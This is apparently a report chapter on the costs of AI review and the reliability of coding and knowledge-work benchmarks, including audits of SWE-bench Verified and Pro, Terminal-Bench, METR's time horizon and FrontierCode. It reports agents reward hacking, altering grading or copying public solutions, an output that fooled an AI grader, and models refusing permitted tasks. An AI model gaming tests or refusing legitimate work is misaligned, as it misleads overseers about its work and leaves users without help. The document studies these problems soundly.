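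How many errors get through also depends on how much the reviewer trusts the model. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check financial briefs written by another model, after he had put a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. No wrong figure got through when he told the reviewer the true error rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times stated in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. The experiment tested only one AI model, so it is weak evidence about people, but a human reviewer who has seen twenty good drafts in a row could easily make the same mistake.

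Faster review would raise the 3.6-times limit, and skipping review would remove it. Skipping review makes sense once errors are rare enough. Suppose a missed error wastes 600 minutes, fixing one before the draft goes out takes 10, and a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error that is there. If a fraction q of drafts contain an error, the first minute of review has about a q/5 chance of finding one, which saves 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if q is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident the model's error rate is below this, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors.

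False alarms cost money too. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) had AI agents audit a fictional Brazilian company's tax filings and priced the results in reais. Missing an ineligible tax credit, for example, costs the tax plus a 75% fine, multiplied by the chance that the authorities notice. For a credit of R$40,000 and a 15% chance, that is R$10,500. Each false finding costs R$250 of an accountant's time. In one test on 60 sets of filings, adding an agent to a conventional rule-checking program found 9 more real defects but also produced 123 false findings. The combination was slightly cheaper on average than the program alone, though the difference was within the margin of error. It would have been more expensive if each false finding had cost more than about R$581. Theodoro and Theodoro treat these results as exploratory because a check on their scoring system failed.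 Still, the results show why a count of correct findings isn't enough to decide whether an agent is worth using.

### Newer cost estimates from 2026

In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), Mercor gave 12 licensed accountants and Claude Opus 5 the same four bookkeeping tasks. Claude met every criterion in all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. At the median US wage, the accountants cost $10.35 per criterion met, 49 times Claude's $0.21.

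This result casts doubt on GDPval's assumption that the professional's own work is always acceptable. If the accountants had met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost roughly $3.80 per criterion, about 18 times as much as Claude. The rest of the cost gap comes from their mistakes. But the tasks were adapted from ones designed to trip up AI models, with hidden requirements that compound, and the accountants had no colleagues to ask. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only about 30%. Claude's $0.21 per criterion also leaves out the cost of review, so it is comparable to GDPval's 474-fold cost figure and not to the 1.18.

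The full benchmark behind those simplified tasks was much harder for the models available in July 2026. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leader, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. Models got up to 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once in eight attempts, but an accountant would have to review the attempts to find a correct one. Raising the budget from $1 to $50 per task helped only the models that had been running out of money.

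Low success rates make the cost per attempt misleading. SemiAnalysis's GDPx website plots scores against the average cost per task, on a scale from $1 to $50. Suppose a model costs $10 per attempt and completes 12% of its tasks. Each completed task then costs $83 in fees, plus $717 to check which attempts succeeded if each review costs $86, as on GDPval. Artificial Analysis also publishes current models' cost per task on GDPval, again excluding the cost of review. Its Elo ratings can't replace w in the formula because they don't compare the models with professionals.

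AI could also do some of the reviewing. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents completed audit paperwork in a median of 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for auditors, not counting senior review and corrections. When ten models reviewed and corrected finished paperwork that might contain errors, they all improved the average score, but they made some documents worse. AI review would therefore leave fewer errors for a human reviewer to find, but it wouldn't make it safe to skip the human review.

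The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a customer service task at a bank, and tokens 20% to 25%, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026). If tokens were free, the bank would save at most a quarter of that cost, while halving spending on oversight would save more than a third.

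## How coding benchmarks score, and how they wear out

Human review limits how much time AI can save and makes knowledge-work benchmarks slow and expensive to run. Most coding benchmarks avoid this by having a program check the work. But two of the best-known coding benchmarks became unreliable within two years of their release, because some of their tests were wrong and models had seen some of the answers.

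### How a SWE-bench task runs

SWE-bench uses pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that the project's maintainers had accepted. Each one fixed a reported issue and included tests. The fix serves as a reference solution, called the gold patch, and the tests are used for grading. For each attempt, the harness starts a container, an isolated environment with the right version of every program the project needs, and loads the project as it was just before the fix. The agent works from the issue, and the harness then saves the agent's edits as a patch and runs the hidden tests. As in the SymPy example, the patch gets credit only if every test passes.

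Coding benchmarks that score with tests are very cheap to run. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.1, running Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $0.50 and took about six minutes per task, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), so all 89 tasks would cost about $45. By contrast, GDPval's 1,980 expert comparisons per model would cost about $170,000 at $86 per review.

The same patch should also get the same grade every time, although differences between computers can make some tests fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure.

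Developers can use the same kind of tests to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. Tests can score millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that used SWE-bench-style tasks for training as well as testing.

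Few knowledge-work tasks offer such a clean signal. The main exceptions are tasks whose results can be checked in a database, as in EnterpriseOps-Gym. A developer can have an AI model grade a memo or a design, but training would then reward any output that fools the grader, like the attractive fake bathroom that GPT-5.5 submitted on the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

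SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to fix faulty tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed fair. Developers then widely reported scores on it when they released models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, and published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

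The company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded one particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name would crash.
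- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't ask for. One set of tests came from a pull request that fixed three problems in SymPy, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that failed those and solved the rest would score 83.6%. The top score was already within three points of that.

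Some models nevertheless passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django, the web framework in the task, had introduced that parameter.

To look for similar cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns at a time. GPT-5 had the gold patch and tried different prompts to get the other model to reproduce it. For the clearest cases, a separate AI judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact fix and wording from the task description.

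This is convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the answers, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to any model's score. The two faults also make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task never mentions, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over a more capable model that hasn't. Once the leading models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, their ranking increasingly depends on the unfair ones. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed".

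### SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues, at Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less likely to appear in training data. Its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. To prevent unfair failures, people rewrote the task descriptions, listed the requirements and, where necessary, gave the names used in the tests.

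The 1,865 tasks come in three sets. The 731 public tasks use open-source projects with licences such as the GPL, which generally requires anyone who distributes software built from the code to share their source code. That gives AI companies a legal reason to avoid training on the code. Another 858 tasks come from similar projects, but Scale AI keeps them private so it can later check whether models have overfitted to the public set. The last 276 use private code that Scale AI bought from startups.

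Models did much worse on the startups' commercial code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of commercial codebases. Part of the gap could also come from models having trained on the public code, since a licence may discourage this but can't prevent it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Measuring from 23.3% probably overstates the progress. Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, so some of the rise may come from better harnesses or looser limits.

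OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of those broken, and a separate team of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

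A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes are undeserved because the tests are too lenient, which was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Other passes may come from lucky guesses about what the tests require, or from memorization.

Some tests require the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task involving an operator called "is not one of". The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the operator should return true, but the test passes only if it returns false. The project's developers later fixed this mistake in their own code, but the benchmark uses tests copied from before the fix.

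In another audit, the company Datacurve used an AI judge to check models' work on 30 random tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026), SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. The figures for DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, were 0.3% and 1.1%. Thirty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large enough to suggest that careful benchmark builders can avoid most of these errors.

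### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a wider variety of tasks, including repairing a payments system, designing a mechanical part, processing medical claims and transcribing choral music from a recording. Tests then check the files the agent produced. Stanford, the Laude Institute and outside contributors develop the benchmark and replace parts that wear out.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Version 2.1 fixed 28 of them. By October 2026, the top four models on version 2.1 all scored between 85.0% and 87.6%, and gaps this small are weak evidence of which model is better. The harder tasks in version 3.0 separated models more clearly. The Terminal-Bench team reports that Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 but by 12.7 points on version 3.0, where the best score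 at launch was 34.4%.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight of the 74 tasks. Two were saturated, meaning every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Two had solutions online, models refused to do two others, and the last two had unresolved technical problems. The team also repaired 19 tasks and allowed eight hours for each one, so the leading models now rarely run out of time.

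In late November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Each model attempted each of the 66 tasks three times, so the scores correspond to 133, 129 and 127 successes out of 198. These differences are too small to show which model is best. The scores also can't be compared directly with the 34.4% on version 3.0, because the models, tasks and time limits have all changed.

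Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks but corrects tests that rejected valid solutions. It also runs the agent's code in a separate process during grading, which makes it harder for that code to tamper with the result. Because the tasks did not change, Artificial Analysis could regrade the models' saved work instead of running every model again, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

Tampering is a problem because agents sometimes try to pass the tests without doing the work, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on 20 very long programming tasks, reports such attempts in 13.8% of runs. The runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, and the leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

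Terminal-Bench's solutions are public and agents have internet access, so an agent might download a solution. Artificial Analysis has an AI judge read the full log of every attempt that passes the tests, and gives zero to any agent that copied the answer or altered the grading. A benchmark with automatic tests can therefore still rely on an AI model's judgment.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

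A patch that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares the tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, and, for comparison, 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

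The maintainers approved only 68% of those human patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge.

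Dividing by 68% is only fair if the maintainers wrongly reject AI patches about as often as human ones. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large either way.

Many of the rejected patches worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

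These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may well be different now. Maintainer approval may have been improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this finding depended on which models METR included.

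#### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around maintainers' standards for merging a patch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and less serious matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the number and importance of the criteria it meets.

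In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

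FrontierCode measures whether the first submission is ready to merge. This is a stricter standard than whether the submission would save the maintainer time, because a real reviewer might leave a comment, wait five minutes for a correction and then merge the patch.

The benchmark still uses tests where it can. It also requires any tests the agent writes to fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. Other checks limit how much of the project the agent may change. An AI model can adapt the grading tests to a solution that uses different function names, so that a sensible patch doesn't fail because of its names, as it could in the `get_annotation` task. AI graders judge readability and style.

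When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Lu and colleagues claim, based on Cognition's own analysis, that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Outsiders can't easily check this because the tasks are private.

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks. In Artificial Analysis' version, an attempt that clears every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, depending on how well it meets the less serious criteria. An average of 50% therefore means the agent cleared every blocker in 50% to 71% of its attempts. Readers also need the pass rate to know how often the agent's patches are fit to merge.

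### METR's time horizon

Replacing a benchmark breaks the record of progress, because a score on the new tasks can't continue the old series. METR's time horizon addresses this by measuring models against the time people need for a task. The original method starts with paying people to attempt the tasks, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper of the same name. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which very slow people affect less than they would an ordinary average.

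Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, P is the model's chance of success, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is 50%, so H is the model's time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, a model would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is based on how long people take, and the model may finish the same tasks in minutes. For reliable work, the more relevant figure is the task length at which the model succeeds much more than half the time.

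GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in 2025, and o3 reached nearly two hours. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

The method stops working well when models can do nearly all the tasks. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, partly to get better estimates for the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already describes the expanded set as nearly saturated. The newest models METR had measured by then included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are now several generations old.

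When a model succeeds at almost every task, its horizon depends on a few very long ones. If ten tasks each take a person 16 hours and β stays at 0.6, a model that completes six of them has a horizon of about 26 hours, while one that completes eight has a horizon of about 79 hours. The two extra successes, which could easily be luck, triple the horizon.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, predicted that METR's tasks would be unable to show a significant difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos. The post also cites an experiment by Epoch AI in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. Measuring today's models properly would require many tasks at least that long, and people to attempt them. Three people each attempting ten three-week tasks would need 90 weeks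 of paid work in total.

Even a precise time horizon would mostly describe programming and similar technical work. On RLI's freelance projects, success didn't fall as the time a professional needed increased, so the kind of curve used to estimate a time horizon doesn't fit them.

### Coding and knowledge-work benchmarks compared

Coding benchmarks usually have a clearer rule for passing. Anyone can run the tests and see which one failed, whereas two experts comparing versions of the same stage plot can prefer different ones. But a faulty test gives the same wrong result however often it is run, while the random errors of GDPval's graders partly cancel out. Somebody who finds a faulty test can fix it and regrade everyone's saved work, as happened with Terminal-Bench 4.1, but a bias shared by expert graders is much harder to find and correct.

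At 40 hours per task, writing FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, about three times as long as having experts grade one model on GDPval. But Cognition can reuse those tasks and criteria for every new model, while GDPval needs experts to grade each new model's work.

GDPval covers 44 occupations, a broader range of work than the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench is somewhere in between, and its medical claims and production planning tasks would fit in a knowledge-work benchmark. It can include these tasks because a program can easily check the answers, but that requirement still excludes most writing and design.

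The risk that models have trained on a benchmark's tasks is greater for SWE-bench than for GDPval, because SWE-bench's problems and solutions were already on the internet when its builders collected them. Experts wrote GDPval's tasks privately, although developers have been able to download the gold subset since 2025. Even when a benchmark keeps its tasks private, as FrontierCode does, developers can still train on similar ones. This is easier for code than for most office work because code can be checked with tests.

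Both kinds of benchmark can wear out quickly:

| Benchmark | Released | What happened later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 | 10 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | November 2025 | Artificial Analysis replaced its successor, 2.1, with 4.0 in September 2026 | 10 months |
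| FrontierCode | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis replaced version 1.1 with 2.0 in November 2026 | 5 months |
| GDPval | September 2025 | Artificial Analysis listed its version as "Legacy" by November 2026 | 14 months |

The "Legacy" label comes from Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, which gives no reason for it. Builders may also replace a benchmark because they found a better design, so not all of these are cases of saturation. GDPval-AA's Elo ratings have no maximum, so saturation is harder to see there.

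How hard a benchmark is at launch probably matters as much as whether it tests code, so the table doesn't prove that coding benchmarks inevitably wear out faster. RLI started near zero around when SWE-bench Pro came out, and its top score was still only 41.3% in November 2026, but it mostly tests multimedia work that models were especially bad at. Still, cheap automatic grading makes it easy for developers to train models on tasks scored by tests, so there is good reason to expect those scores to rise quickly.

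Merge-based grading is less simple than running tests, but it measures something closer to what an employer wants. It also introduces the kind of disagreement found in grading knowledge work. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, and GDPval's experts often disagreed about which deliverable was better. FrontierCode's blockers work like the all-or-nothing criteria in Harvey's legal benchmark, and both benchmarks use an AI model to judge part of the result.

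Even under this system, code has the advantage that a grader can run it. A patch that looks elegant but doesn't work will usually fail a test before anyone considers its style, whereas RLI's automated grader often accepted work that a human evaluator would reject.

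## Whether the two kinds of score rise together

Coding scores are much cheaper to produce than knowledge-work scores, and an employer can use them to distinguish weak models from strong ones for other professional work. They are much less useful for choosing among the best models of a given month, whose ranking often changes from one benchmark to the next.

### The case for one general ability

Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank models, calculating the rank correlation for each pair. This is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The median across all pairs was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, had a median of 0.79, while pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, had a median of 0.68. A model's rank on a coding benchmark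 therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

Factor analysis tests whether a single hidden ability could produce correlations like these. In its simplest form, it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = λ × g + e

where g is the model's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is everything else, including luck and skills that only this benchmark requires. If scores and abilities are both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, λ² is the share of the variation in scores that general ability explains. The correlation between two benchmarks should then be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.72.

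Three analyses of benchmark scores each found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a loading above 0.76 for all ten benchmarks it analysed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses both methods on data that include GDPval.

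| Analysis | Data | Share of all variation in the first dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, and models with at least eight scores | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79.4% |

Epoch AI's figure is probably lower because it used more varied benchmarks, including video, spatial puzzles and computer-aided design. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

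Analyses of older models don't all agree on how many abilities underlie the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two of these analyses. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, while Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning.

Zhu's analysis is the most relevant to office work. It uses a 6 July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, in which the same model can appear several times at different effort settings. Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two tests of customer service. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

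After rescaling, the 12 benchmarks have 12 units of variation in total. The first dimension accounted for 9.53 units, far more than the 1.79 that random data of the same size would rarely exceed. The second accounted for 0.91, below its random-data threshold of 1.57. Under a rule Zhu set before the analysis, the data supported one dimension, with no separate ability for economic tasks.

Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Describing each model with three numbers instead of one raised this to 81%, so a single number leaves out some useful information. But the improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks less well overall, three numbers predicted the scores less accurately than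 one.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, GDPval and Terminal-Bench both loaded mainly on the same one. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether coding and office-work scores rise together, and it suggests that they do. However, Terminal-Bench 2.1 includes data processing and system administration as well as coding, which may account for some of what it shares with GDPval.

### Newer models are better at nearly everything

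Scores on two benchmarks can easily correlate highly across several years of models, even if the skills they test are unrelated. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and Epoch AI notes that models so far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. For example, GPT-2 would do worse than Opus 4.5 at both preparing tax returns and fixing bugs.

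In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Release date and model size, without any benchmark scores, explained 46% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so its size is uncertain. Removing the trend also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because of improved data and training.

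Someone choosing a model compares a handful of recent ones, and the correlation among those will be lower. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of scores in the smaller group divided by the spread across all models, the correlation in the smaller group is roughly

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Applied to Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, the formula gives 0.54 for a group with half the spread and 0.31 for a group with a quarter of the spread. It assumes that benchmarks differ by about the same amount at every level of ability, which may not hold at the top. Still, it shows how one general ability can account for most of the variation in scores across the whole dataset while the leading models seem to rank in a different order on each benchmark.

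### The same models on three leaderboards

The table compares current results on GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode, with effort settings in brackets. The GDPval-AA ratings are from Artificial Analysis as of 26 November 2026. The Terminal-Bench scores are also from Artificial Analysis, in late November, except for the three marked with an asterisk, which are from Snorkel AI. The FrontierCode results are Cognition's own for version 1.1, which LLM Reference collected in July and October. They cover the 100 hardest of the benchmark's 150 tasks, a subset that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* calls Main.

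| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 (max) | Not in top 3 | 54.6, first (medium) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 67.2% | Not in top 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1767 (max) | 57.9%* | Not in top 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 (high) | 65.2% (high) | Not in top 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 (max) | 53.9%* | 53.4, second (medium) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not in top 15 | 58.2%* | Third (max) |
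| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in top 15 | 64.1% (max) | Released later |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored very well on both GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench. Gemini 4 Carbon came second on Terminal-Bench but was 133 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA. With that gap, Opus would win about 68% of their head-to-head comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra came third on Terminal-Bench, but no OpenAI model made the top 15 on GDPval-AA.

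Four of these models have scores on both GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.8. This is weak evidence that the scores rise together, because random rankings of four models would produce a correlation at least that high one time in six, and the Terminal-Bench scores come from two testers. A correlation that included FrontierCode would be based on even fewer models.

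The comparison also depends on the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 got its best published FrontierCode score at medium effort, but its GDPval-AA rating was 30 points higher at maximum effort than at the next setting down. A buyer who always uses the same setting won't get both of the results in the table.

Two benchmarks of professional work can also disagree with each other. Seven models appear in both Kan and colleagues' launch ranking for GDPx and the top 15 of GDPval-AA:

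| Model | Rank of seven on GDPx | Rank of seven on GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2 | 7 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Muse Wonder | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 7 | 6 |

The squared differences between the models' two ranks add up to 36, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 36/(7 × 48), or 0.36. With seven models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.45 for 20 models. So 0.36 doesn't establish any association between the two rankings, although leaving out every model below GDPval-AA's top 15 also lowers the figure. When a coding benchmark and an office benchmark rank different models first, the reason may therefore be unrelated to coding.

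Comparisons by a single tester avoid some of these problems, and their results are mixed. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results from a coding benchmark in June. But on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of banking, consulting and legal work, Fable 5 scored 45.0%, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash at 49.6%. Each score had a margin of error of about 4 points, so Fable 5 may not have been worse, but it clearly didn't lead by close to 20 points.

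Surge AI tests coding agents on 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgment, such as choosing an architecture or spotting hidden risks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 50.6%, and also leads Surge AI's tax benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Fable 5.1 by more than 13 points on the coding tasks (45.6% against 32.2%), but the two were less than half a point apart on the tax benchmark.

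By contrast, one model did well on both kinds of test in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on a test of financial analysis and tied with GPT-6 Astra for first on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPx

The clearest recent split between coding and other work is within GDPx. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the new GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 9.6% at the beginning of November. Yet they describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, one of the benchmark's eleven domains.

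An overall score can hide a weakness like this. If every domain counts equally, scoring 20 points lower than a rival on software engineering lowers a model's overall score by less than 2 points.

The results in several other domains depend on more than ability:

- **Biology, cybersecurity and alignment.** Safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting these tasks. Gemini 4 Neon, a new Google model, is the best at biology, but Kan and colleagues think this is probably because its competitors refuse more often.
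- **Law and finance.** The default grading gives no partial credit, and the tasks are so hard that it barely separates the models.

Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking, which leaves out the three domains with refusals and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider both rankings defensible. A biotech company should probably use the one that counts refusals, since a model that won't do the company's work is no use to it, however capable. The ranking without refusals is better for judging whether abilities rise together, because a refusal doesn't show how skilled a model is.

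Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found a similar pattern. In its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra on the firm's broad index but nothing on its index of coding agents. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the broad index and lost 3 on coding. Most of Sol's loss came from one test of answering questions about code, where it left out key facts more often than the previous version did. Two releases from one company can't establish a general rule, but they show that a model can improve at a wide range of work without improving at coding.

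### Longer projects were not harder on RLI

METR's time horizon would be very useful for forecasting office automation if longer office tasks were also harder for AI. An eight-hour horizon would then mean that a model could do most tasks that take a designer or an accountant less than a day.

RLI gives little support for this. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on RLI were about the same or slightly higher for projects that had taken professionals longer. The times came from the freelancers who had done the projects, so inaccurate guesses by outsiders are unlikely to explain this result.

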